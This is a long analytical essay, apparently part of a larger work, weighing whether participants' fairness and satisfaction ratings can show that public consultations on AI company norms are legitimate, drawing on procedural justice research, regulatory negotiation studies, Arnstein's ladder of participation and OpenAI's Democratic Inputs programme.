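Members of the middle group could see that they had no influence over the goal, because the experimenter had already set it. They still thought the procedure was fairer than the silent students did. This result is hard to explain on Thibaut and Walker's account alone, and it is the best experimental reason to think that participants in an advisory forum can sincerely call it fair without believing that they have any power.

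Thibaut and Walker weren't entirely wrong, though. Speaking before the decision was better than speaking after it, as you would expect if people also care about influence. Some of that difference may also be about respect, because asking for someone's opinion after you have made up your mind is a bit rude. Comparing silence with late voice, and late voice with early voice, therefore doesn't cleanly separate the value of respect from the value of influence.

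The experiment is limited because the stakes were low, the event was short, and the students had little reason to resent the experimenter. More importantly, the students knew whether the decision had already been made. A member of a company forum usually doesn't, so her fairness rating could reflect feeling respected, hoping to influence the decision, or both. Critics add that a sponsor could exploit the effect by letting people speak instead of giving them power over the decision.

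### The argument in steps

Proponents of the procedural justice view rarely write about AI forums, but their argument carries over fairly easily:

1. A collective decision works only if the people who wanted something else accept it.
2. People are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair.
3. Participants are the best witnesses to how the organisers treated them.

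If all three are true, participants' fairness ratings are evidence that the losing side will accept the result. The ratings would then have a serious political use beyond measuring whether participants enjoyed the event.

### Why acceptance by losers matters

The opening step rests on what political scientists call "losers' consent", the idea that democracies survive only if the people who lose elections go along with the result. Anderson, Blais, Bowler and their co-authors found in *Losers' Consent* (2005) that losers tend to support the political system less than winners do, although not everywhere. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, they used survey data from 1999–2000 on 18 older democracies and 15 post-Communist countries. Dawson (2026) adds that democracies need restraint from winners.

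Elections may not be the best comparison for AI norms. In the University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy*, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson distinguishes losing an election from losing on a concrete decision between elections, such as a school closure or a new wind farm. Concrete decisions affect people more directly, and the whole system can lose legitimacy if people have a lasting sense that these decisions are unfair. A rule about what a chatbot remembers is closer to a concrete decision than to an election.

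In *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, researchers ran a survey experiment that randomly assigned 2,146 people in Ireland to be winners or losers of three referendums. Each further loss reduced people's acceptance of the decision and their belief that the process was legitimate. After three losses, they also thought less of the political system as a whole. A company that repeatedly consults the public and keeps disappointing the same people should expect similar effects.

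A company needs losers' consent less than a state does, because a user who hates a chatbot's rules can often switch to another chatbot. The company needs that consent more when its product is hard to avoid or when several companies adopt the same norms. I think the argument from losers' consent is therefore sound for an industry-wide standard and weaker for a single product.

It also means that the ratings that matter are the losers' ratings, and the headline figures from AI consultations pool everyone. Suppose 80 of 100 participants like the final recommendations and 95% of those call the process fair, while only 40% of the other 20 do. The organiser can truthfully report that

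(80 × 0.95) + (20 × 0.40) = 84

participants out of 100 found the process fair. Yet most of the people whose acceptance is in doubt thought that it wasn't. Splitting the ratings by whether people got what they wanted would cost almost nothing.

### Does perceived fairness produce acceptance?

Some of the best evidence comes from what people did rather than what they said. In the 1980s, New Jersey sent car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory but non-binding arbitration hearings. Officials hoped to save the courts time, but the cases took longer. MacCoun recounts that the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because many parties preferred a hearing. In surveys, they ranked telling their side above winning or keeping costs down.

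This result supports non-binding AI consultations less than it appears to, because the New Jersey litigants were free to reject the arbitrator's decision, whereas in an AI consultation it is the company that is free to reject the participants' advice.

Later research on arbitration in federal courts found that people's decisions to accept an award depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was than on the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). A coefficient of 0.47 means that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness goes with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance, if the other factors in the analysis stay the same. Tyler and his colleagues found a similar pattern among criminal defendants. Even those with long prison sentences thought better of the authorities if they believed the process had been fair.

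Tyler and Yuen Huo also surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. People's acceptance of the outcome was much more strongly associated with trust in the authority's motives (0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) than with the fairness of the outcome (0.09). This result is encouraging for a sponsor whose decision will disappoint some people.

The wider evidence on politics is also positive, though mostly correlational. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) combined 69 samples totalling 50,814 respondents. The average correlation between perceived fairness and favourable political attitudes was about 0.43, so perceived fairness accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in those attitudes (0.43 squared). The results varied very widely between samples, so the average is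 a poor guide to any particular case.

The correlation was 0.51 for attitudes to political institutions but 0.40 for attitudes to decisions, rules and procedures. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) described the same pattern in earlier research, in which fair procedures mattered more to people's view of an institution and fair outcomes mattered more to their view of the result. A well-rated forum may therefore improve people's view of the AI company more than their view of the norm the forum produced. However, Gulevich and colleagues deliberately excluded studies of private companies because companies are not state authorities, so extending their result to Meta or OpenAI is a guess, though a reasonable one.

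Some evidence also counts against this step. Experiments on political decisions have found that the strongest influence on acceptance by far is whether people get the decision they want. Fair procedures increase acceptance, but not enough to make up for losing. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that fairness matters less when people have a strong moral conviction about the outcome. In one of her experiments, people who had separate evidence that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair, however fair the trial had been. People also have strong moral convictions about some AI norms, such as what a chatbot should tell a girl considering an abortion. I expect a fair process to win over people with mild preferences much more easily than people with moral objections.

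### Compliance and the direction of cause

Tyler's most ambitious claim is that fair treatment makes people obey the law by leading them to see an authority as legitimate. Tyler and colleagues (2015) wrote that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as effectively as fear of punishment does.

His early evidence came from interviewing the same people in Chicago twice. Their views of the police and courts at the first interview predicted their later compliance better than their early compliance predicted their later views. This is better evidence than a single survey because it gives some idea of which came first, but something else, such as a general respect for rules, could still have caused both.

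The effect on compliance also tends to be small. In Tyler and Huo's Californian survey, the coefficients were lower for compliance than for acceptance, at 0.12 for trust and 0.06 for fair treatment. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 64 studies and found these correlations.

| Relationship | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
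|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy | 0.47 | 22% |
| Perceived legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 2% |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 1% |

The direct link from fairness to compliance disappeared in an analysis of only the studies that followed people over time, but the links from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance remained.

Researchers have also argued for decades about which way the first of those links runs. The political scientist James Gibson thought that people who already see an institution as legitimate give its procedures the benefit of the doubt. In a 1987 survey about the US Supreme Court, he found a correlation of 0.42 between fairness and legitimacy and 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that this was what their theory predicted.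 If fairness works only through legitimacy, its effect on acceptance should be

0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06

which is almost exactly what Gibson found. The reply is clever, but it shows only that Tyler's theory fits the data. A theory in which legitimacy causes both of the others would fit too, since it also predicts a correlation of about 0.06. Mondak, in *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice*, concluded that neither side could settle the matter with the evidence it had.

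MacCoun thought it almost certain that perceived fairness and belief in legitimacy influence each other, which still seems the most reasonable view. Walters followed young men with long records of delinquency and found that their belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but not the reverse. But Pósch's thesis, *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, used a randomised trial of policing in Scotland and several further experiments, and found support for the view that fair treatment has a causal role. The evidence that fair treatment makes people more law-abiding is weaker. Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the newer studies in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and still saw no good evidence of a causal effect.

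Gibson's worry applies to AI consultations. People who already like a company are more likely to accept its invitation, enjoy the event and call it fair, so their ratings would partly measure the goodwill they brought with them. Organisers could check for this by asking participants beforehand how much they trust the company and seeing how well their answers predict their fairness ratings.

The dispute over compliance matters less, because members of the public rarely have to obey an AI company's norms. The company needs people to put up with the rules and not campaign against them. The evidence for that kind of acceptance is considerably better, though it concerns attitudes more than behaviour.

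### Participants as witnesses

A participant can report very reliably on some parts of her treatment. She knows whether anyone interrupted her and whether she had time to finish, and she knows better than any outside observer whether she felt respected. These are the things that count if Lind and Tyler are right that fairness is mostly about respect.

Participants also seem willing to criticise. MacCoun considered whether they give good ratings to seem like good sports, and pointed out that participants in experiments readily condemn plainly bad procedures. Experience doesn't change people's standards much. In the New Jersey research, lawyers thought the process was fairer than their clients did, but both groups gave more weight to how well they were treated than to the money.

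Participants find it harder to judge whether the person in charge listened. Esaiasson and colleagues found that people reward politicians who seem to have paid attention to their views. Politicians gained more by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, which fits the group-value account. But people who disliked the policy found it hard to believe that politicians had been responsive. In the Irish experiment, too, losing may have damaged perceived legitimacy partly by making the procedure seem less fair, although chance alone had decided who lost.

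Outcomes therefore influence what people say about procedures. Their testimony still has value, especially when it goes against this influence. A loser who says she had a fair hearing is more credible than a winner who says the same, because she is speaking against her own inclination.

In a company forum, the most important listening happens after participants leave, so their judgements are evidence of the legitimacy of the event but not of the sponsor's response to it.

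### From perceived to normative legitimacy

So far the argument supports a conclusion about perceived legitimacy. Participants who call a procedure fair, especially those who lost, will probably be somewhat readier to accept the result. That doesn't settle whether the result deserves acceptance, and the psychologists mostly don't claim it does. Brockner and Wiesenfeld stated that they were studying people's perceptions of justice, not an objective definition of it. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, notes that Thibaut and Walker didn't openly discuss their theory of procedure in terms of legitimacy.

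Tyler follows the sociologist Max Weber in treating legitimacy as something that people grant to an authority. If legitimacy is only that, a decision is legitimate when enough people believe it is. But participants themselves don't seem to think so. Someone who calls a forum fair would usually take it back if she learned that the organisers had written the conclusions in advance, because her claim was about the forum itself and could be wrong.

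A more modest premise is that respectful treatment is part of what makes a procedure legitimate. Many people would accept this whatever they think about the psychology, since ignoring or humiliating people is wrong even if the decision turns out well. If so, participants' ratings are evidence of normative legitimacy, but only of the part they can observe. A forum could treat everyone respectfully and still be illegitimate because it left out the people with the most at stake, or because the company had no right to decide the question.

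Another possible premise is that people's judgements carry moral weight when they don't know which procedure would benefit them. The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, describe an experiment in which Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues used this idea. Some people knew the evidence in a dispute favoured them, some knew it was against them, and some didn't know either way. Those who didn't know preferred procedures they believed helped the weaker side, as long as both sides could communicate and keep some control.

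I find this the most promising of the three, and it suggests an easy improvement. Organisers could ask people to judge the procedure before they learn the result, and again afterwards. The earlier answer would be less affected by winning or losing. It still wouldn't be fully impartial, because participants know whether they use the product and roughly what they want from it.

Even impartial people can misjudge a procedure if they don't know how it works. Thibaut and Walker's students thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest, but in other experiments it gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the facts than an investigation by a neutral third party did. The students couldn't see this defect from a description of the procedure. Thibaut and Walker proposed using adversarial procedures for conflicts of interest and neutral investigation for disputes about what is true.

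Sevier tested whether the public sees disputes in this way. People thought that cases about who committed a murder were mainly about truth, and that cases that required comparing someone's conduct with a reasonable person's were more about justice. They were more willing to see a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the kind of dispute. Disputes about AI norms include both kinds. A participant's sense that everyone got a fair hearing is relevant to whether a chatbot may play the part of a romantic partner, since that is largely a question of values. A fair hearing does much less to settle whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe enough to offer, which is largely a question of fact.

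## The case that satisfaction is the wrong thing to measure

A forum can give everyone a fair hearing on medical chatbots and still recommend a rule that harms patients. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks researchers should care most about failures like that, and that participants' ratings are a poor way to detect them. Other critics are more concerned about power, and point out that people can be pleased with a process in which somebody else decides everything. Answering one objection doesn't answer the other, because a panel's power doesn't determine whether its rules are good.

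### Satisfied participants and bad policy

Coglianese (2002), in *Is Satisfaction Success?*, objected to using participants' satisfaction to judge public hearings, advisory committees and other ways of involving people in regulation. Researchers who study private disputes use this test, and it makes sense there because a settlement between a landlord and a tenant, for example, usually affects only the two of them. Regulatory disputes are about public policy, which also binds people who didn't take part, and a survey of participants leaves those people out.

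Suppose 25 organisations negotiate a fuel standard that is worth $1 million to each of them and costs each of 100 million drivers 50 cents. The net effect is

(25 × $1,000,000) − (100,000,000 × $0.50) = −$25,000,000

All 25 negotiators have good reason to be satisfied, and the country is $25 million worse off.

Coglianese gives two real examples in *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success*, an essay in The Regulatory Review adapted from his 2003 book chapter. In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency had the car and oil industries and environmental groups negotiate a petrol standard to reduce smog. All signed the agreement. MTBE, the key additive in the new petrol, then leaked into groundwater across the country, and legislators and regulators tried to ban it. In the same decade, California restructured its electricity market after extensive public participation. The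 main players agreed to cap retail prices but let wholesale prices float, which suited them while wholesale prices were low. When wholesale prices rose, the arrangement caused havoc for utilities and their customers.

These cases show that satisfied participants can produce a bad policy, but not that satisfaction makes one more likely, since Coglianese picked them because they failed. He also cites no survey of participants in either case and infers their satisfaction from their agreement. His preferred test would have been slow to reveal the problem with MTBE, because the leaks became known only after the rule was in force.

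He argues, more provocatively, that satisfaction can be a bad sign. Regulation exists to make firms do things they would rather not, and firms take part in rule-making more often and in greater numbers than anyone else. If they leave satisfied, the rule may be too weak. A group can also satisfy all its members by agreeing only on what no one objects to, or by talking itself into believing its policy is good.

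This claim needs some adjustment for AI consultations, where the participants are members of the public and the norms would restrain the company. The warning sign would therefore be the company's satisfaction rather than the panel's. The original claim still applies when participants expect to use a product whose downsides fall on other people. Someone who would like a pair of AI glasses may be happy with a permissive rule about recording in public, while the people she films have more reason to object. A random sample helps because it includes people who would never buy the glasses, but its average rating could still hide their objections.

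Coglianese also thought that satisfaction was hard to measure and interpret. A good illustration comes from interviews that the researchers Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein held with people who had negotiated rules with the EPA. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, report that two judgements about the finished rule had the same effect on how people rated the process. Each extra point for the rule's benefit to the respondent's own organisation raised the rating of the process by 0.3 on an 11-point scale. So did each extra point for the rule's economic efficiency. Suppose one participant thinks the rule is five points better for society than her colleague does, and another thinks it is five points better for her employer. Both of their ratings rise by

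5 × 0.3 = 1.5

points, and nobody who sees only the ratings can tell which of them was thinking of the public.

Coglianese would judge ways of involving the public by the decisions they lead to. His criteria are effectiveness, efficiency and equity, which roughly mean whether a policy achieves its aim, does so at a reasonable cost, and shares the benefits and burdens fairly. He accepts that satisfaction data can be useful feedback for the people who run the discussions.

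### The legitimacy benefit

Jody Freeman, a law professor, and Langbein use the same interviews to defend asking participants. The interviews covered negotiated rule-making, in which an agency brings the affected groups together to agree on a draft, and conventional rule-making, in which the agency writes the draft and then invites comments. Kerwin and Langbein interviewed over 100 participants in eight negotiated rules, and later interviewed participants in six conventional rules matched for subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. Participants described only the rule they had worked on and were not asked which method was better.

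| | Negotiated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about the issue, the technical facts or other parties' positions | 62% | 17% |
| Said the EPA had encouraged them to take part | 65% | 33% |
| Thought everyone who should have been involved was involved | 66% | 52% |
| Thought some party had disproportionate influence | 48% | 44% |

Participants in negotiated rulemaking were also more satisfied. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the type of rule, the kind of organisation each person represented and how much it stood to gain. Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit" and think it matters more than whether negotiation saves time or prevents lawsuits.

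Freeman and Langbein have a decent answer to the suspicion that satisfied participants are simply people who got their way. Participants in negotiated and conventional rule-making thought they had about the same influence on the EPA overall, so the negotiators' extra satisfaction doesn't seem to have come from extra power. The negotiators weren't easy to please either, since 95% of them named something they disliked. Freeman and Langbein add that a rule can both please its negotiators and serve the public. The EPA must also put a negotiated rule out for public comment like any other, and opponents can challenge it in court.

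Freeman and Langbein are less convincing about why people were satisfied. Participants had put a lot of work into the negotiations, and people tend to think well of things they have worked hard on. They reply that this is largely irrelevant, because participants accepted the rule whatever the reason. That is a fair point about perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't show normative legitimacy, because an agency could produce the same acceptance for a bad rule by making people work hard on it.

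Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as the acceptability of the regulation to the people who helped to develop it. This makes participants' approval count as legitimacy and still leaves out Coglianese's drivers. Freeman and Langbein acknowledge that a process isn't legitimate if outsiders think the insiders gained at their expense, but they knew of no study that had measured outsiders' views. They didn't measure the quality of the rules either, so their only evidence that the rules were better was the participants' opinion.

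Lawsuits are a rough check on whether the acceptance was real, since people who accept a rule shouldn't need to sue over it. In 1997, Coglianese found that opponents had challenged 50% of the EPA's negotiated rules, compared with 26% of its rules in general and 35% of its major ones. Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiation, said the research was seriously flawed. He also pointed out that none of the challenged rules matched what the negotiators had agreed, which suggests that people may have sued because the agency departed from the deal. Kerwin and Langbein found that opponents challenged negotiated and other rules about equally often, so even on that more favourable count, happier participants didn't mean fewer lawsuits. Freeman and Langbein offer a plausible guess that the EPA chose the more contentious subjects for negotiation, in which case an equal rate would be an achievement.

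One of the eight negotiations covered by the interviews was about clean fuels. It looks like Coglianese's own example, the negotiation that led to the MTBE rule, although Freeman and Langbein date the negotiations to the 1980s and Coglianese dates his to the early 1990s. When asked who had too much influence, 36% in the clean fuels negotiation named regulated businesses, and nobody did in the others. If it is the same case, some participants who agreed to the deal had also noticed something wrong with how they reached it, which a satisfaction score alone would not have shown.

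The legitimacy benefit is probably smaller in AI consultations. The EPA's negotiators represented organisations that would be affected by the rule and could fight it, so their acceptance mattered a lot. If 1,545 people accept a chatbot policy, they are a tiny share of chatbot users, and their acceptance doesn't show whether everyone else will think better of the policy because a forum discussed it. A company can also adopt a recommendation without a formal comment period or judicial review, so the safeguards that Freeman and Langbein rely on are mostly absent.

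### No agreed measure of a good norm

A more basic difficulty with Coglianese's proposal is that his criteria work best when people agree on what a policy is for. A standard for cleaner petrol is supposed to reduce smog, and scientists can measure smog. The purpose of a rule about chatbots as romantic partners is much less clear. It might be to relieve loneliness, to prevent dependence or to leave adults free to make their own choices, and a rule that is effective for one of these aims may be terrible for another. The sponsor consults the public partly because nobody has settled which aim should come first. An evaluator who picks one aim and scores the result against it has answered the question that the participants were supposed to discuss.

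Even a norm that everybody accepts can be hard to evaluate. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) reviewed all ten projects in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, most of which collected abstract principles. Moats and Ganguly point out that it often isn't obvious whether someone has upheld a principle, or what to do when two conflict. Their example is "The wisdom of elders is important", which American Republicans and Democrats might both endorse, but which gives a chatbot almost no guidance on everyday tasks.

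One of the ten teams, from the University of Washington, tried to avoid this problem by asking about cases. In one, a user wants to know how to remove a guest who has overstayed and has hit him. Legal experts listed the details that might change the right answer, such as which state the user lives in and whether the guest has committed an assault. An AI model can then write versions of the case with those details changed, and participants choose between possible responses to each. Evaluators can then check whether a chatbot responds as participants wanted in a specific situation. But this measures how faithfully the chatbot follows participants' judgements, so a faithful chatbot will score well even if those judgements are bad.

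The difficulty is smaller for norms that depend on questions of fact, such as the safety of medical advice. Coglianese is right that evaluators of these norms should look at the results, even when satisfaction is high. For norms that depend mostly on values, evaluators may be able to judge only the procedure. Satisfaction is still not a good measure of it, because they can judge a procedure in other ways, including by who took part, what they could discuss and what happened to their advice.

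### Voice without power

The objection about power would apply even if every consultation led to an excellent policy. Its classic statement is *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She had seen officials use "participation" for almost anything, so she ranked its forms by how much power they gave citizens.

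| Rung | What citizens get | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full managerial power | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the seats where decisions are made | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | The ability to negotiate with those in power | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A role as advisers, while those in power keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will heed them | Tokenism |
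| 3. Informing | Information, often with no channel for a reply | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Sessions meant to "cure" them | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on committees that rubber-stamp decisions | Nonparticipation |

The AI consultations described so far are on the fourth or fifth rung. Arnstein thought consultation could be a legitimate step towards something better, but was a sham if the people in power offered nothing else. She complained that those in power measured participation by how many people came to meetings, took brochures home or answered a questionnaire, when citizens had only "participated in participation". The same complaint would apply to a survey of how much they enjoyed it.

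One of her cases shows how little approval can mean. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white discussed where to put six playgrounds for small children. The city planned four for the white district and two for the black one. When several black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical explanation about land costs. Most of the residents plainly didn't understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers at the meeting could see that fairer options existed.

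In the other case, residents signed a proposal for a neighbourhood centre that would cost $2 million a year and proudly told their neighbours they had helped bring it about. After it opened, they found that it only referred people to the same agencies across town, which now refused to see anyone without a referral slip. A survey on the day they signed would probably have found high satisfaction and a strong sense of influence.

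Arnstein meant her ladder to be provocative, and she admitted that it was a simplification and that reality might have 150 rungs. It is also harder to apply to AI. The people she wanted to empower lived in the neighbourhoods that officials were rebuilding, which gave them a strong claim to decide. A few hundred people from an online survey panel have a much weaker claim to make rules for everyone who uses a chatbot, so moving a company forum up the ladder would give its participants more power without necessarily making the resulting norms more legitimate. Her main point still holds, though, because a questionnaire about how people feel about a process doesn't measure how much power they have.

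### Why a sponsor might prefer to grant voice

Arnstein showed that participation could be empty, and in 1985 the psychologist Ronald Cohen explained why someone in charge might want it that way. By MacCoun's account, Cohen argued that when companies invite employees to take part in decisions, the two sides have conflicting interests, so an employer may offer limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment."

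This reasoning applies fairly well to AI companies. A company and its users want different things at least sometimes, and the company gives up much less by letting users speak than by giving them control over a product. If people who have spoken are readier to accept what the company decides, the company has a reason to offer voice instead of control, whether or not it also has good intentions. On this account, high ratings are what the company gets in return for offering voice, so they can't also serve as evidence that it treated people justly.

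MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword for this reason. People's desire for voice and dignity helps a diverse society settle its conflicts peacefully, but it also leaves them open to manipulation by whoever controls the procedure. In one case, a colleague of MacCoun's watched lawyers negotiate a settlement in front of a judge, with no clients present. One lawyer warned that his client might refuse because she was hoping for a proper hearing, so the judge dressed as he would for a trial and let her give her account from the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom. She then agreed to the settlement. In another case, an insurance executive asked MacCoun how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

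The woman in the courtroom would very likely have said she had a fair hearing, but she had no influence on the terms because the lawyers had agreed them before she spoke. MacCoun's stories are anecdotes, but an experiment supports the same conclusion. In the study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who gave their views too late to change anything still felt more in control than those who never spoke. This weakens the case for using sense of influence as a measure, because it rose when the students had no actual influence. Those students knew the decision was final, and the researchers warned that the effect was even more likely when a decision-maker hides that nobody's input will count.

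### Adaptive preferences

A deeper worry than people misjudging how much power they have is that they judge it correctly and have stopped wanting more. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning that a person comes to want only what she can get because she can't get anything else. The standard example, made famous by Jon Elster, is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox could truthfully report that he is satisfied without them. But his situation produced that satisfaction, so it is poor evidence that the situation is fine.

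Suppose a participant in a consultation says she is happy to advise the company and leave the decision to it. She has never seen a company give its users a binding vote, so she doesn't think of one as something she could want. If she would have preferred a vote had one been offered, her satisfaction shows only that she has adjusted to a world in which companies decide.

Psychologists have found a possible mechanism for this. MacCoun describes Robert Folger's theory that people resent an outcome when it seems poorly justified and they can easily imagine a better one. If they can't imagine a better one, they should resent it much less. In two later experiments, having no say bothered people most when a different outcome had nearly happened. Research on "system justification", the tendency to see existing arrangements as legitimate, has found that disadvantaged people sometimes misremember evidence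 in ways that justify their position. But MacCoun doubted how far this tendency explains the research on fair procedures. Much of that research concerns disputes between ordinary citizens, where the result is weak evidence about the system. Fair procedures also matter less to minorities who feel detached from the wider society, when they ought to matter more if fairness were mainly a way for the disadvantaged to console themselves.

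Arnstein describes a case that resembles an adaptive preference but differs slightly. Survey after survey reported that poor mothers wanted playgrounds for small children more than anything else. Nobody had told most of these women what else they could ask for, so they chose something modest that they thought they had a chance of getting. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. They may have wanted insurance all along and not bothered to ask, so perhaps they had adapted only their answers and not their desires. Organisers can fix this fairly easily by telling people the options. An adaptive preference is harder to shift, since a person who has stopped wanting something may go on not wanting it for a while after it becomes available.

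The danger with this argument is that critics can use it to explain away any favourable answer, by believing participants who complain but saying that those who are content have adapted. MacCoun noted that scholars are uneasy about telling ordinary people that they misunderstand their own lives, and with good reason. Adjusting to what you can't change is also often healthy, and someone who lets a company decide because she would rather spend her time on other things has not necessarily been treated unfairly.

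Organisers could test this charge by describing a binding version of the forum, explaining its costs, and asking participants which version they would choose. If most still preferred to advise, the adaptive explanation would become much less likely. Organisers could also ask participants both before and after they know the result. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure before they knew the result wanted whatever would get them the best outcome, while people who already knew the result judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. You would expect that shift if people lower their demands once nothing can change. Tyler and his colleagues instead thought that people overestimate their own self-interest until experience teaches them what they really value. MacCoun didn't think either was obviously the right time to ask, since people can deceive themselves before a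 decision as well as after it.

### Participants who know they are only advising

Defenders of consultation reply that participants often know they are only advising and value it anyway. They may like learning about the subject, want to put their experience on record, or think a small chance of influence is worth giving up a weekend.

The EPA study supports this up to a point. Scholars had predicted that groups would hesitate to join a negotiation because the agency wouldn't promise to adopt the result. None of the people Kerwin and Langbein interviewed raised this as a concern about joining. They liked learning best, and it came up in 43% of the answers about the good points of the process. But these were mostly professionals backed by lawyers and lobbyists, and they could still comment on the rule or go to court afterwards. Freeman and Langbein also cautioned that participants might have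 rated the process lower at the end if they had thought the agency ignored their work.

Participants also noticed who was in charge. When Kerwin and Langbein asked what had counted as consensus, 45% of those in conventional rule-makings answered "what EPA wanted", and none of the negotiators did. Overall ratings were lowest where people gave that answer. This partly helps the defenders, because it suggests that participants are not so easily pacified, but it also suggests that people mind having no power when they can see it. The comparison is only a correlation, and the two kinds of rule-making differed in many other ways.

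The reply works well against Cohen. A participant who knows that her role is advisory isn't being manipulated, and her satisfaction is evidence that she got what the sponsor offered. Organisers who want to rely on this should ask participants what they believe will happen to their advice, since the reply fails for anyone who believes that the company has to follow it. The reply is weaker against the argument from adaptive preferences, because a participant can know she is an adviser without ever having considered that she might be anything else. Even a fully informed participant can speak only for herself, and her willingness to advise doesn't show that the company was entitled to make the decision.

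MacCoun suggested that researchers look for mismatches between what people believe about a procedure and how the authorities actually use it, which they can do without first settling what justice requires. He also thought researchers had spent too long studying citizens and should study how authorities choose a procedure, how they describe it to the public, and when they use it.

### Surveys of a process that participants could only partly see

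OpenAI's programme seems to be an example of such a mismatch. The company gave ten teams $100,000 each and asked for methods that could work online with at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly read the company's call for proposals and the teams' reports, and spoke or wrote to members of six teams. They found that the teams had worked hard to make their discussions fair and transparent to participants, and that most had surveyed participants afterwards. OpenAI, meanwhile, did not disclose its models' training data or the details of how it trained, retrained and restricted them.

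The gap matters because a principle has to pass through all those stages before it affects anybody. Someone at the company has to select and interpret it. In one common method, a second AI model then grades the chatbot's answers against a list of principles, and the chatbot learns from the grades. The company may also add separate restrictions. A participant could correctly rate the discussion as completely transparent and still have no way to find out whether her principle made it through these stages. Moats and Ganguly accept that OpenAI had reasons for its secrecy, including the risk that people would use the details to get round its safeguards. They still ask whether something essential to democracy is missing when participants can't look "under the hood".

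OpenAI said openly that the results weren't binding. Marci Harris, of the civic organisation POPVOX, told a conference on civic technology that without anything at stake such exercises were merely "market research". That is too sweeping if applied to all consultation, since a public inquiry can advise a government without being market research. But it is a fair challenge to put to a company, because market research also asks people what they want from a product, leaves the decision to the firm, and can be very pleasant to take part in.

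The teams were mostly happy with the programme and said that OpenAI hadn't tried to steer them. But many had the impression that the company wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. These are impressions from a small number of people. OpenAI didn't answer Moats and Ganguly's questions, but it did go on to work with some of the teams. If OpenAI did already have a plan, the programme repeated the courtroom case on a larger scale, with sincere organisers and contented participants whose discussions came too late to matter. Surveys of the participants couldn't have shown this, because even the teams, who knew more about OpenAI's intentions than the participants did, were guessing.

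Two of the projects give some idea of what the ratings reflected. In one, groups of three or four people talked on video calls moderated by a chatbot. The chatbot was sometimes clumsy, but participants generally seemed to enjoy the calls and said they had learned from them. The other, from the University of Illinois, tried different voting methods with disabled people in the United States and with people from the Global South. Satisfaction with the methods differed between people who had trusted AI beforehand and people who hadn't, but not significantly between the two groups. The survey was therefore at least partly measuring an attitude that participants already had. OpenAI itself observed that people who were anxious about AI may have been less willing to take part, which would push the ratings up further.

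Moats and Ganguly also raise the problem of who sets the agenda. Most of the teams asked participants for principles that an AI model should follow, and one team said that OpenAI preferred answers in that form. A person who is asked how a chatbot should behave has little opportunity to say that she doesn't want one. The argument about adaptive preferences applies most directly to AI here, because participants can be satisfied with their choice even if the option they would have liked best was never mentioned.

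To see what a more open question would produce, Moats and Ganguly ran a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts. They expected complaints that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western, but this didn't bother the teachers. When ChatGPT instead offered a sentence about the festival of Durga Puja, the teachers laughed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they were charmed or amused at how crude the attempt was. A teacher then raised a concern the researchers hadn't thought of, that students would learn to predict the questions if schools across the country used the same tool. One informal session proves very little, but it shows how a discussion can bring out a concern that a list of principles or a satisfaction form would have missed.

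Ubuntu-AI, one of the ten projects, went further towards giving participants a stake. Led from the University of Michigan, it worked with artists in Africa on an image generator that would learn from their work with their consent. The system would trace each image back to the artists whose work it drew on, so that they could receive credit and payment. An artist could then check part of her actual influence herself by looking at which images had used her work and what she had earned from them.

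## The case for using self-reports to find faults in a process

Even Coglianese accepts that satisfaction data can be useful feedback. That suggests a middle position: surveys can find faults in a process but can't certify it. An evaluator could certify a process only by ruling out every serious fault, including any that participants couldn't see, whereas one person who noticed a fault is enough to reveal it. If the software kept skipping a woman's turn to speak, she may be the only person who knows, and a survey is a cheap way to learn about it from her.

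On this view, criticism is stronger evidence than praise, because participants usually have reasons to be generous. A complaint can still be mistaken, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the process is at fault.

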